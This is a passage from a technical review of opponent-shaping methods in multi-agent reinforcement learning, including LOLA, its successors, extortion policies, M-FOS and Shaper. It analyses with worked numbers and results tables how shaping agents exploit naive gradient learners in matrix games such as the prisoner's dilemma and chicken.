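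Foerster and colleagues concluded that each player has an incentive to switch from naive learning to LOLA, and that higher-order versions of LOLA bring no further gain. Their scores support the first claim. Switching to LOLA raises a player's score from -1.99 to -1.28 when the partner is naive, and from -1.54 to -1.04 when the partner uses LOLA. They took the lack of gain from higher orders as a sign that two LOLA agents are in equilibrium among local, gradient-based learning rules, but didn't claim to have proved it.

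"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" warned that an adversary using global search might exploit LOLA. M-FOS, which doesn't differentiate through its partner's update, later exploited LOLA. The arms race between shaping agents therefore seems to stall only when they use the same kind of gradient ascent and add higher-order derivatives.

### Learning only where to start

A shaper can also influence a learner without using any special update rule during play. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method of this kind called Meta-MAPG. Training chooses only the agent's starting policy. From then on, the agent and its partner both follow the gradients of their own returns. The objective is

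maximise over φ₀ the expected value of V_S(φ₁, θ₁) + V_S(φ₂, θ₂) + ... + V_S(φ_L, θ_L)

where L is the number of updates and the expectation is over the partners the agent might meet. The gradient of this objective has three parts. One is the ordinary policy gradient for the first episode. Another, the "own learning" part, tracks how the start changes the agent's later policies. The "peer learning" part tracks how the start changes the partner's later policies, and it plays the same role as LOLA's extra term. An earlier method, Meta-PG, lacks the peer-learning part and so treats the partner's learning as something the agent can't affect.

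In the prisoner's dilemma, Kim and colleagues trained the Meta-MAPG agent against 400 randomly drawn partners and tested it against 40 new ones. Half of the population were "cooperating personas", which cooperate with a probability above one half in every state, and the rest were "defecting personas", with probabilities below one half. Each match lasted up to seven updates. The agent cooperated in the first episode, then exploited its partner as the partner tried to cooperate. In rock-paper-scissors, it lost slightly in the first two episodes and won by more later.

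Meta-MAPG's advantage in the prisoner's dilemma shrank as the match went on because the partner learned to defect more often. Its total reward was still 13.77, compared with 6.13 for Meta-PG. These totals count only the shaper's reward, so they don't show whether the partner fell below its security level.

Another baseline was LOLA-DiCE, a version of LOLA that works from sampled play. It learned to defect from the start, and its partner soon defected too. Foerster and colleagues had found that both players gained, but they used exact gradients and five-parameter policies. Kim and colleagues' agents used recurrent neural networks and had only a few updates in which to influence their partners, so the mutual gain may not carry over to such conditions.

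Lu and colleagues built M-MAML to compare M-FOS with a method like Meta-MAPG over 100 updates, because Meta-MAPG itself scaled only to seven. M-MAML has essentially the same objective as Meta-MAPG but uses exact returns and gradients. It earned -1.25 against a naive learner, which earned -1.28. Both players cooperated in nearly three quarters of rounds.

The near-equality makes sense because M-MAML's starting policies were generally close to tit-for-tat across ten training runs, and no partner can do much worse than a tit-for-tat player over a long game. But M-MAML follows its plain gradient after the start, and in the small model that gradient lowers r. The reciprocity probably lasts because training can pick starting cooperation probabilities very close to 1, where the logistic function slows any change.

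Match length may explain why Meta-MAPG took advantage of its partners and M-MAML mostly didn't. In Meta-MAPG's matches of seven updates, a partner has little time to respond to a betrayal, and after the last update it can't respond at all. The episodes after the last update make up a much smaller part of M-MAML's matches, which have 100 updates. This explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also differ in their policies, partners and payoffs.

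### Successors to LOLA

Most later work on gradient-based shaping tried to fix what happens when two shapers meet, and much of it tested nothing else. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, showed that two LOLA agents can push each other away from an outcome that is good for both. Their example is a tandem bicycle whose riders face in opposite directions. The riders pedal with forces x and y, and their losses, which they try to minimise, are

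L₁ = (x + y)² - 2x and L₂ = (x + y)² - 2y

In the tandem game, each of two riders prefers to pedal forwards, but their bicycle moves coherently only if their forces, x and y, nearly cancel. Two naive learners can settle at any point where x + y = 1, and their losses there average 0. Two LOLA agents each pedal harder, expecting the other to ease off. Neither does, and with a step size of 0.1 their losses average 4/9. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

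Against a naive learner, the same expectation is correct. If one rider uses LOLA and the other learns naively, the equations give a total force that settles at 1.125 for the same step size. After that, LOLA pedals 0.025 harder at every update and the learner eases off by the same amount. Each update lowers LOLA's loss by 0.05 and raises the learner's by 0.05, without limit. LOLA also gains at the learner's expense in chicken, where it drives straight and the naive learner swerves. The learner's gain in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore largely due to the game, in which the learner cooperates only if the shaper gives it something in return.

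Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), restores the third term that LOLA dropped and multiplies the shaping term by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks when shaping would work against convergence and as the players approach a resting point. This should also halt the endless drift against a naive rider. In the prisoner's dilemma, SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat and did about as well as LOLA, but these experiments paired each method only with itself, so they don't show how SOS and a naive learner would divide the gains.

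Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, address a different flaw, which is that a LOLA agent models its partner as naive even when the partner also uses LOLA. A second-order LOLA agent instead assumes a first-order LOLA partner, which is wrong if the partner is also second-order, and the updates can diverge as the order increases. COLA trains two neural networks to output mutually consistent updates f₁ and f₂, meaning that f₁ is the best gradient step for the first player given that the second will make the update f₂, and vice versa. Willi and colleagues proved that consistency doesn't remove LOLA's arrogance, since consistent updates can still push players away from good resting points in the tandem game.

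Ordinary LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner, so this inconsistency doesn't arise when it faces one. COLA would model a naive learner incorrectly, much as second-order LOLA would, and so might gain less against it than LOLA does. This is a guess, because Willi and colleagues tested the methods only in self-play.

Their experiments do confirm that the look-ahead rate matters. In the prisoner's dilemma, every method they tested ended in mutual defection at a rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, LOLA learned tit-for-tat and COLA learned a noisier version of it. In the small model, a naive partner likewise hardly cooperates when the rate is very low.

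LOLA's results also depend on how its policy is parameterised. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Zhao, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) applied an invertible linear transformation to the five parameters of each memory-one policy. The players could still express the same policies, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. With neural networks in place of the five parameters, LOLA often ended in unconditional defection. Two networks with different weights but identical behaviour could also change very differently after one LOLA update.

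POLA, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour rather than its parameters. In its ideal form, it assumes that the partner updates in the same way, so agents that behave identically get identical updates. Practical versions reached reciprocal cooperation more reliably than LOLA.

That invariance is less clearly an advantage against a naive learner, whose steps depend on its parameters. Two learners with the same behaviour but different parameters can respond differently to the same shaper, and a shaper that ignores this difference will mispredict at least one of them. One of the practical versions avoids this problem by modelling the learner's update as an ordinary gradient step, while still limiting changes in the shaper's own behaviour.

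## Fixed policies that make yielding the best reply

LOLA and its successors keep adjusting their policies while the learner learns, but a shaper can also fix its policy beforehand. This works if the learner's best reply to that policy also benefits the shaper, because the learner then learns that reply by following its own reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the reply that benefits the shaper is to cooperate, and in chicken it is to swerve.

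### An extortion policy, worked through

The best-understood policies of this kind are Press and Dyson's extortion policies, which keep the extortioner's gain over the mutual-defection payoff at χ times the other player's gain. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) gives these policies for a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and -1. Subtracting 2 from a score converts it to the main scale.

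The table gives the extortioner's probability of cooperating after each outcome. The last column shows these probabilities when the extortion factor χ is 3 and another parameter, φ, is 1/7.

| Previous round | Extortioner cooperates with probability | With χ = 3 and φ = 1/7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 - φ(χ - 1) | 5/7 |
| Extortioner cooperated, learner defected | 1 - φ(2χ + 1) | 0 |
| Extortioner defected, learner cooperated | φ(χ + 2) | 5/7 |
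| Both defected | 0 | 0 |

In this example the extortioner's move depends only on the learner's last move. It cooperates five times out of seven after the learner cooperates and never after the learner defects, so r = 5/7 and d = 0 in the small model from the first section.

Each time the learner cooperates, it loses 1 and the extortioner gains 2. The extortioner then cooperates in the next round with probability 5/7, so on average it loses 5/7 and the learner gains 10/7. The learner's net gain is 3/7 and the extortioner's is 9/7, three times as much. The learner can change how often this exchange happens but not how much each player gains from it. If the learner always cooperates, it earns 3/7 per round and the extortioner earns 9/7, or about -1.57 and -0.71 on the main scale.

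The learner gains from cooperating because r - d is 5/7, which is above the threshold of one half. At exactly one half, the learner would earn the same whatever it did. *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021) calls such a policy an "equalizer". A naive learner facing an equalizer has a gradient of zero, so it stays where it started.

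The parameter φ scales every probability of switching from one move to the other, so it sets how quickly the extortioner reacts. Halving φ from 1/7 to 1/14 changes the four probabilities to 6/7, 1/2, 5/14 and 0. This slower extortioner spreads its response to a cooperative move over several rounds, but the response still adds up to 5/7, so the long-run scores stay the same. Discounting makes a slow response worth less to the learner. At γ = 0.96, the response is worth about 0.69 of a cooperative move when φ is 1/7 and 0.66 when φ is 1/14, both still above one half.

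### How much to demand

At the largest φ that keeps all the probabilities valid, the extortioner cooperates with probability r = (χ + 2)/(2χ + 1) after the learner cooperates. A learner that always cooperates then earns 2r - 3 on the main scale, and the extortioner earns -r. As χ grows, r falls towards one half, the learner's score falls towards its security level of -2, and the extortioner's score rises towards -0.5. This limit of -0.5 is the ceiling from the second section and the game's Stackelberg value, the most a player can earn by committing first against a partner that plays its best reply.

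An extortioner that demands more has to wait longer for its payoff, however. The learner's slope is 2r - 1, which equals 3/(2χ + 1), so a learner facing an extortion factor of 20 learns about 14 times more slowly than one facing tit-for-tat. The table compares four factors in the small model, for a learner that uses the logistic function and starts by cooperating half the time. The last two columns show the extortioner's average score over a short and a long learning period, in which the step size times the number of updates is 100 and 1,000, respectively.

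| Factor χ | r | Extortioner at the end | Learner at the end | Extortioner's average, short period | Extortioner's average, long period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1.05 | -1.01 |
| 3 | 0.71 | -0.71 | -1.57 | -0.85 | -0.74 |
| 7 | 0.60 | -0.60 | -1.80 | -0.85 | -0.64 |
| 20 | 0.54 | -0.54 | -1.93 | -0.99 | -0.64 |

The best factor lies between 3 and 7 in the short period and between 7 and 20 in the long one. A shaper that counts its return over all of learning should therefore stay below the ceiling and demand less from a slow learner than from a fast one. Even the harshest policy in the table gives the learner slightly more than the baseline of about -2.

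### Whether the learner gets there

The best reply doesn't help the shaper if the learner gets stuck before reaching it. Press and Dyson conjectured from simulations that a player who keeps improving its own payoff will end up cooperating with an extortioner. According to Mirani and McAvoy, Chen and Zinger later proved the stronger result that every path along which the learner's payoff keeps rising leads to full cooperation.

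The proof requires 2P < S + T < 2R, meaning that when only one player cooperates, the joint payoff must lie between those for mutual defection and mutual cooperation. On the main scale the three terms are -4, -3 and -2, so the condition holds. It also holds for payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 and 4, 3, 1, 0. The theorem applies to games without discounting and gives no bound on how long the learner takes. A learner that starts out almost certain to defect could take a very long time.

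Outside these conditions, some learners get stuck. Mirani and McAvoy tried payoffs of 5, 4, 3 and 0, where two defectors together earn more than a defector and a cooperator. They tested 100 policies, each either extortionate or as even-handed as tit-for-tat. Against every policy, some learners ended in mutual defection, on average from about 15% of starting points. None of the prisoner's dilemmas in the shaping experiments has payoffs like these.

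The more relevant failures occur with ordinary payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a fixed policy outside the extortion family. One such policy cooperates with probability 0.997 after mutual cooperation and below 0.02 after anything else. Both players earn much more if the learner always cooperates (2.57 for the learner and 3.29 for the shaper) than if it always defects (1.06 and 0.99). But about 61% of 100,000 random starts ended in defection. This is probably because mutual cooperation almost never gets going unless the learner already cooperates steadily, so a small increase in cooperation earns it almost nothing.

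A different policy led learners to one of three end points, where they scored between 1.81 and 1.87. The shaper's score at these points ranged from 0.80 to 3.77, and learners most often ended at the one where it scored 0.80.

Such traps were a minority among the 1,000 random policies that Mirani and McAvoy sampled, but a shaper has good reason to avoid them. Extortion policies avoid them by making the relationship between the two players' scores linear. In the worked example, the learner gains 3/7 for each extra cooperative move whether it cooperates rarely or nearly always, so cooperating more never lowers its payoff.

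Extortion earns a high score when the other player changes its behaviour in response, as a naive learner does. Knight and colleagues ran a tournament of 204 strategies, most of which had no reason to give in. An extortion policy with a factor of 2 won 85% of its matches but came 200th by average score, because about 65% of its rounds were mutual defection.

### What trained shapers find

Meulemans and colleagues tested whether optimisation alone would produce such policies. Their shaper was a memory-one policy that stayed fixed while a naive learner took a series of gradient steps. They calculated exactly how each of the shaper's probabilities affected its total return, including through each of the learner's updates. Even shapers that started out always defecting learned to draw naive learners into unequal cooperation.

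A naive agent would be stuck at that starting point, because cooperating once with a defector only lowers its payoff. The shaper can escape because its objective also counts what the learner does later. In a related analysis, where training mixed naive learners with other shapers, Meulemans and colleagues found that a constant defector's gradient is nonzero only for the probability of cooperating after the learner has cooperated and the shaper has defected. The shaper benefits from raising this probability even before it reaches the one-half threshold, because even a small reward slows the learner's move toward defection, and each extra cooperative move by the learner adds 2 to the shaper's payoff.

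To test whether the trained shapers had learned extortion, Meulemans and colleagues fitted the extortion formula to 64 trained shapers and 64 random policies. For each policy, they chose the χ and φ that minimised the squared differences between the formula's four probabilities and the policy's. The formula fitted the trained policies well and the random ones poorly. They didn't expect a perfect fit, because the formula comes from a theory that has no discounting and is based only on final payoffs, while their shapers maximised return over the whole of learning.

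Random policies are an easy comparison, though, because any policy that rarely cooperates after mutual defection would fit better than most of them. Knight and colleagues give general conditions for extortion, which simplify on the main scale. The policy must never cooperate after mutual defection, and its probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation must equal the sum of its probabilities after the two mixed outcomes. The worked example meets these conditions, since 5/7 = 0 + 5/7. Always defecting also meets them, but with a factor of -2 (a defector gains 2 for every 1 the learner loses), so one must also check that the factor is above 1. The formula that Meulemans and colleagues fitted includes this requirement.

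Lu and colleagues found similar evidence by training M-FOS against a partner that sees M-FOS's next policy before play begins, then takes a thousand steps of gradient ascent to find a near-best reply. M-FOS can normally gain by changing its policy between updates, but this partner always adapts to the new policy before they play. M-FOS can therefore only pick a policy whose best reply benefits it, which puts it in the same position as a shaper with a fixed policy.

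M-FOS averaged -0.71 in this test, the same as the extortioner in the worked example. If the partner cooperated fully, that score implies an extortion factor of about 3. The inequality from the second section, 2V_S + V_L ≤ -3, caps the partner's score at about -1.58, and a partner that plays its best reply can't score below -2. The straight-line relation between the two players' payoffs is stronger evidence for extortion than the average score.

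M-FOS still fell about 0.2 short of the ceiling, possibly because near the ceiling the partner is almost indifferent between cooperating and defecting. A small error in M-FOS's policy could then make the partner defect and leave both players at about -2.

Balaguer and colleagues' Good Shepherd looks for a fixed policy directly. They trained it on 12 two-player games and compared it with simple strategies such as tit-for-tat, always defecting and always cooperating. It did clearly better than all of them in the prisoner's dilemma, but only matched the best one in the other 11 games. That makes sense if a simple strategy is close to the best commitment in those games. In chicken, for instance, a driver who always goes straight gets the top payoff once the learner swerves. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of the simple strategies extorts, and tit-for-tat can't earn more than -1 against a cooperator.

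Balaguer and colleagues found the same pattern with two training methods. One differentiates through the learner's updates, as Meulemans and colleagues did. The other tests many slightly altered versions of the shaper's policy and moves towards those that earn more, so it needs no access to the learner's parameters or learning rule.

In Khan and colleagues' tests, Good Shepherd's policy was much gentler than the one in the worked example. It scored -1.0 in the prisoner's dilemma and its learner scored -1.3, which implies that the shaper cooperated in about 80% of rounds and the learner in about 90%. Relative to mutual defection, the shaper gained only about 1.4 times as much as the learner. Good Shepherd can play any memory-one policy, including an extortion policy, because each observation in the matrix games includes the previous round's moves. Khan and colleagues call it memoryless, meaning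 that its network carries nothing over from one round to the next.

The reason it demanded so little is unclear. Khan and colleagues' learners used PPO, which limits each update and so may make them learn slowly, and the table above suggests that a milder policy works better against a slow learner. The difference could also come from the optimiser.

Matching pennies shows the limit of fixed policies. A learner that reaches its best reply earns at least its security level, which is 0 in that game, so the shaper can't make a lasting profit. Khan and colleagues found that Good Shepherd scored 0.0 there. To hold a learner below its security level, a shaper has to keep it away from its best reply.

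A fixed policy can also shape learners in ways that benefit them, if its designers give it that goal. Balaguer and colleagues trained a policy for a game in which four participants each chose how much of an endowment to put into a common pool, the pool grew by 60%, and the policy divided it among them. They trained it to maximize the participants' average welfare rather than a payoff of its own. It produced higher welfare than several standard rules for dividing the pool, both with artificial learners and in an experiment with 236 groups of people. The human result is less certain because many people dropped out. Random moves replaced theirs during play, and the analysis excluded those moves, which made up 39% of all responses.

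### Chicken: the advantage of committing first

In chicken, the shaper doesn't have to offer the learner anything in return for swerving. If the other driver goes straight with probability p, swerving earns -p on average, and going straight earns (1 - p) - 100p, or 1 - 101p. Swerving is therefore better when p is greater than 1%. In the language-model version of the game, where the penalty for crashing is much smaller, the threshold is about 14%.

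The learner's slope towards swerving is 100p - 1, where p is the probability that the other driver goes straight. If p is one half, the slope is 49, compared with at most 1 in the small model of the prisoner's dilemma. Lu and colleagues' learner takes steps of size 1. If the learner is undecided, a single step shifts its parameter by 49 × 0.25, or about 12, which reduces its chance of going straight to about 5 in a million. The logistic function is almost flat there, so the learner hardly changes afterwards, whatever the other driver does.

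This probably explains why two naive learners averaged 0. Each learns to swerve almost at once and then keeps swerving. The outcome isn't an equilibrium, since either driver could earn 1 by going straight, but by then both learn too slowly to discover this. A shaper only has to go straight while the learner swerves. The table shows Lu and colleagues' results for each pairing.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
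|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | Naive learner | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA | Naive learner | 0.94 | -0.97 |
| M-FOS | Naive learner | 0.97 | -1.03 |
| M-MAML | Naive learner | 0.27 | -0.27 |
| LOLA | LOLA | -85.96 | -85.96 |
| M-FOS, random start | LOLA | -0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS, learned start | LOLA | 0.5 | -1.5 |
| M-MAML | LOLA | -0.42 | 0.40 |
| M-FOS | M-MAML | 0.86 | -1.08 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | -0.01 | -0.01 |
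| M-MAML | M-MAML | -0.15 | -0.15 |

In chicken, LOLA and M-FOS both drive straight and get nearly the highest possible score against a naive learner. LOLA scores almost as high as M-FOS, although it scored much lower in the prisoner's dilemma. Looking one step ahead is enough in chicken because one step makes the learner swerve, and driving straight is the best reply to a driver who is about to swerve.

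M-MAML gains less. After choosing its starting policy, it follows its plain gradient, which pushes it towards swerving if the other driver goes straight more than 1% of the time. It therefore probably can't keep up a threat for long.

Two LOLA agents show the same arrogance as in the tandem game, but with far worse payoffs. They averaged -85.96, which means they crashed in about 86% of rounds. Lu and colleagues conclude that LOLA keeps heading straight whether or not its opponent swerves.

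LOLA's persistence in going straight lets it beat M-FOS when both begin with random policies. LOLA usually starts going straight after its first update, and by then M-FOS faces an opponent that won't swerve. M-FOS's best reply is to swerve, so it averages -0.94 while LOLA averages 0.87. A random start doesn't hurt M-FOS against a naive learner, because almost any random policy goes straight often enough to make the learner swerve.

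The result reverses when M-FOS can also learn its starting policy, because it can then commit before LOLA does. M-FOS earns 0.5 and LOLA earns -1.5. These scores add up to -1, and each crash takes 200 off the pair's total, so they crashed in about 0.5% of rounds, the equivalent of crashing throughout half of one of the 100 inner episodes. The crashes probably come early, before LOLA has learned to give way, and they push LOLA half a point below its security level of -1. Both matches have the same players and game, so the 1.44-point improvement in M-FOS's score comes from the chance to move first.

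The naive learner can be exploited because it always responds to the other driver's current policy, which lets the other driver choose first. When it swerves, swerving is its best reply to that policy, so a better estimate of its gradient wouldn't help it.

A learner that refused to swerve would do better only if the other driver gave way. M-FOS gave way to LOLA, so refusing can work against a shaper that adapts. Against a policy that never changes, the learner loses 100 per round for as long as it refuses, and two agents that both refuse end up like the pair of LOLA agents.

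## Changing policy faster than the learner can follow

A shaper can hold a learner below its security level by changing its own policy between the learner's updates, so the learner never settles on a best reply. The shaper rewards cooperation until the learner cooperates almost all the time, then defects while the learner is still adjusting, and resumes the rewards before cooperation collapses.

The idea is older than LOLA. In *Playing is believing*, Chang and Kaelbling describe a "bluff and bash" cycle, in which an agent plays a decoy policy until its opponent has adapted, then immediately switches to a policy that beats the adapted opponent. The opponent never learns to expect the switch because it assumes that the agent's policy is fixed. Chang and Kaelbling programmed the cycle by hand, but M-FOS and a later method called Shaper learn similar behaviour.

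### Quick to start cooperating, slow to stop

In the small model from the first section, the learner cooperates with probability q, which is the logistic function of a parameter θ. The learner's payoff has a slope in q of +1 against tit-for-tat and -1 against constant defection. After each inner episode, θ therefore rises by α · q(1 - q) against tit-for-tat and falls by the same amount against constant defection, where α is the learner's step size. For the prisoner's dilemma learner in Lu and colleagues' experiments, α is 25 on the per-round scale.

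A learner that cooperates half the time is on the steepest part of the logistic curve. One episode of tit-for-tat raises θ by 25 × 0.25, or 6.25, which takes the learner from 50% cooperation to 99.8%. The curve is almost flat there, so defection lowers cooperation much more slowly. The odds of cooperation, q/(1 - q), are about 500 to 1, and each episode of constant defection lowers that ratio by only about 25. It takes 24 such episodes to bring the learner below 50%.

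A shaper that knows the learner's current policy doesn't have to wait for the collapse. The table shows one cycle in the small model, starting with a learner that cooperates 76% of the time.

| Inner episode | Shaper plays | Learner cooperates | Shaper earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tit-for-tat | 76% | -1.24 | -1.24 |
| 2 | Always defect | 99.7% | -0.01 | -3.00 |
| 9 | Always defect | 99.3% | -0.01 | -2.99 |
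| 14 | Always defect | 97% | -0.07 | -2.97 |
| 15 | Always defect | 93% | -0.14 | -2.93 |
| 16 | Tit-for-tat again | 73% | -1.27 | -1.27 |

Over the first 15 episodes, the shaper averages -0.11 and the learner -2.87. One generous episode lets the shaper defect in the other 14, and it can repeat the cycle for as long as the learner keeps the same learning rule.

The cycle is profitable only because the learner takes large steps. If α were 1, the same episode of tit-for-tat would raise cooperation from 76% to 79%, and one episode of defection would undo nearly all of that. In the limit of very small steps, the learner loses nothing over a full cycle. Its payoff above -2 in each episode is the slope times q, and θ moves in proportion to the slope times q(1 - q). The ratio of the two depends only on q, so the learner's gains under tit-for-tat offset its losses under defection by the time it returns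 to its starting point. A learner with large steps moves too far after one episode of tit-for-tat and then needs many small steps under defection to return.

These numbers are only a guide to the experiments, where the learner has five probabilities instead of one and has to learn each from the rounds in which it applies.

### What M-FOS does between updates

M-FOS is a neural network that chooses policies. Lu and colleagues call it a meta-policy. After each inner episode of a matrix game, the network receives the policies both players just used, each given as five numbers. It has one hidden layer of 256 units and outputs a probability distribution, from which M-FOS draws the five probabilities that make up its next policy.

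The learner meanwhile takes a gradient step against the policy that M-FOS is about to replace. In the next episode, the learner has therefore adjusted to the old policy but faces a new one. The learner's step depends only on the two policies that M-FOS receives, so M-FOS has enough information to anticipate the learner's next policy, even though it isn't given the learning rule.

Both players start from random policies, and the process runs for 100 updates. Lu and colleagues train the network in one of two ways. The first, PPO, runs batches of 4,096 meta-episodes and makes the network more likely to produce policies that led to high later returns. It discounts each successive episode by a factor of 0.99, so the last of 100 episodes still counts more than a third as much as the first. The second, a genetic algorithm, tests 2,048 variants of the network on 128 meta-episodes each, keeps the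 best one and randomly changes it to produce new variants. Unlike LOLA, both methods work without derivatives of the learner's update, so they can optimize over all 100 updates.

Lu and colleagues plotted one run against a naive learner in the prisoner's dilemma. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperative enough. It then alternated between an extortion-like policy and a defecting one, and the learner's policy swung back and forth in response. This is the cycle from the small model, except that M-FOS gives up less in the reward phase, since an extortion policy reciprocates cooperation less often than tit-for-tat does.

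The average scores of -0.51 for M-FOS and -2.14 for the learner include the opening phase. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, the learner gets its score for the same reason as in the small model: its gradient steps are too slow to reach the best reply before M-FOS changes policy again.

The same article reports that M-FOS led every opponent in the test to full mutual cooperation when it maximised the average reward of both players instead of its own. The extraction therefore comes from the objective, since the same training method can equally teach cooperation.

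### Two optimisers, two kinds of outcome

These scores come from PPO, which did better than the genetic algorithm against naive learners. The main results table in Lu and colleagues' paper shows only the better optimiser's results for each opponent, but the appendix gives both. The table below adds the cooperation rates that the scores imply. M-MAML, described in the section on LOLA, learns only a starting policy.

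| Partner | Optimiser | M-FOS earns | Partner earns | M-FOS cooperates | Partner cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | PPO | -0.51 | -2.14 | 40% | 95% |
| Naive learner | Genetic algorithm | -0.745 | -1.69 | 63% | 94% |
| LOLA | PPO | -1.03 | -1.02 | 98% | 97% |
| LOLA | Genetic algorithm | -0.73 | -2.09 | 36% | 82% |
| M-MAML | PPO | -0.84 | -1.52 | 71% | 93% |
| M-MAML | Genetic algorithm | -0.67 | -1.86 | 54% | 93% |

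PPO and the genetic algorithm got the naive learner to cooperate about equally often, but they differ in how much M-FOS cooperated in return. With the genetic algorithm, M-FOS looks much like a fixed extortion policy with a factor of 4, which would earn -0.67 and leave a fully cooperative learner with -1.67. Such a learner has no reason to start defecting, so only the PPO version had to keep changing its policy to prevent defection.

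Against LOLA, the order is reversed. Training M-FOS with PPO led to almost complete mutual cooperation, while training it with the genetic algorithm pushed LOLA's payoff below -2. In the main table, M-FOS drives both the naive learner and LOLA below the payoff for mutual defection, but neither optimiser did that to both. A developer who trained M-FOS with PPO alone would have concluded that it exploits naive learners and cooperates with LOLA.

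Taking the better result makes sense for judging how vulnerable an opponent is, since an attacker could try both optimisers and keep the one that worked. However, that result is a poor guide to how M-FOS typically performs.

The PPO result against naive learners has been replicated reasonably well, with Lee and colleagues' rerun matching it closely. In tests in *Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023), M-FOS earned -0.56 and the learner earned -2.02 ± 0.06, which isn't clearly below -2. When Lee and colleagues changed the payoffs to 5, 3, 1 and 0, M-FOS earned 3.88 per round over 50 inner episodes and the learner earned 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it could have guaranteed itself.

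Together, these results support the claim that M-FOS can take nearly everything above the learner's security level. In some experiments M-FOS also pushes the learner below that level, but this further loss is small and depends on the set-up, and Shaper causes larger losses.

### Shaper: one network that remembers

M-FOS's approach to matrix games doesn't extend to larger games, because a network can output five probabilities after every episode but not the thousands of weights in another neural network. For these games, Lu and colleagues split M-FOS into two recurrent networks, which update a memory at every step. One processes the last episode and outputs a short summary. The other uses the summary to play the next episode, and its memory resets when the episode ends.

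Khan and colleagues presented Shaper in 2023 and published it in 2024. It replaces the two networks with one recurrent network that plays the game itself. The network's memory carries over from one inner episode to the next and resets only when a new learner arrives.

Khan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of memory. "History" is a record of the current episode, which lets an agent punish or reward the other's recent moves. "Context" is a record of earlier episodes, which shows how the other agent has been changing. Good Shepherd, the fixed-policy method from the previous section, has no context and at most one round of history.

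Khan and colleagues trained Shaper with evolution strategies, the derivative-free method also used in one version of Good Shepherd. In their matrix games, the learner has a memory-one policy and trains with PPO. It updates after each episode of 100 rounds, for 100 episodes.

The learner plays many games in parallel and learns from all of them at once, but each copy of Shaper's memory covers only one. Khan and colleagues therefore blend each memory with the average over all the parallel games. The blending made M-FOS learn faster in the prisoner's dilemma but had no significant effect on Shaper.

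In the finite prisoner's dilemma, Shaper earned -0.1 and its learner -2.8, while M-FOS earned -0.6 and its learner -2.3. Both pairs had a joint score of -2.9, but Shaper earned 0.5 more than M-FOS. The M-FOS pair's scores imply that M-FOS cooperated in about 27% of rounds and its learner in 83%, compared with the 10% and nearly 100% calculated earlier for Shaper and its learner.

Shaper's scores are close to the small model's -0.11 and -2.87. The match is partly luck, because the learner in the small model follows an exact gradient and the learner in Shaper's experiment uses PPO. Still, the small model shows that a learner with large steps is enough to produce such a lopsided result.

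Khan and colleagues suspect that M-FOS did worse than Shaper in one of their grid worlds because its two-part design is harder for evolution strategies to optimise, not because it is less capable in principle. The same may be true in the matrix game, where M-FOS's network has 5,360 parameters compared with 1,104 for Shaper's.

Shaper's advantage also depends on how long the players interact. Lee and colleagues tested it with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A model trained on 100 episodes of 100 rounds earned 3.63 per round in that format but only 2.67 in 50 episodes of 20 rounds, below the payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation. Training new models in the shorter format raised the score to 2.97, but only one of the three met the standard Lee and colleagues had set in advance for a successful reproduction.

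### Freezing one of the players

If extraction depends on the shaper changing its policy, it should disappear when the shaper stops changing. Lee and colleagues tested this with DUOS, a shaper they built that adjusts its policy after each episode using an update rule learned in training. They took the policy DUOS had reached after 50 episodes and replayed the match with DUOS fixed at that policy from the start. The learner began from the same policy as before.

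| | DUOS keeps changing | DUOS uses its final policy throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's cooperation in the last episode | 92.9% | 14.1% |
| DUOS's payoff in the last episode | 4.39 | 1.37 |
| DUOS's average payoff | 3.96 | 1.42 |
| Learner's average payoff | 0.90 | 1.15 |

The learner fell below its security level of 1 when DUOS kept changing its policy, but stayed above it when DUOS kept its policy fixed. DUOS's final policy works only on a learner that earlier policies have made cooperative. The test doesn't rule out that some other fixed policy could extract a lot from the learner, as extortion policies do, but DUOS wasn't relying on one.

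In Khan and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma test, the learner stopped updating after two episodes, which Shaper had not encountered in training. Rewards could no longer change the learner's behaviour, so the best plan was to work out its final policy and play the best reply.

Shaper defected against learners that had stopped adapting while defecting, and exploited those that had stopped while cooperating. It scored -0.8 and the learners scored -2.0. A version without memory of earlier episodes scored -1.25, and the learners it faced scored -1.75. Good Shepherd kept the policy it had used for learners that were still adapting.

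Memory across episodes lets a shaper run a cycle and also detect when a learner has stopped responding. A learner therefore can't protect itself just by switching off its updates, unless the policy it stops at is already hard to exploit.

### Matching pennies: profit from lag alone

In the prisoner's dilemma, a shaper can gain both by exploiting the learner's slow reactions and by offering the learner a deal, and the two sources of gain are hard to separate. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so no deal can benefit both players, and any lasting gain must come from the delay before the learner responds.

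The size of that profit depends on the learner's step. Let X be the shaper's lean towards heads, from -1 for always tails to +1 for always heads, and let Y be the learner's lean. Suppose the learner wins when the coins match. Its payoff is then XY and the shaper's is -XY. If the learner adjusts its lean directly by gradient steps of size a, its next lean is Y′ = Y + aX. Squaring both sides and rearranging gives the shaper's payoff in one episode:

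-XY = (Y² - Y′²)/(2a) + aX²/2

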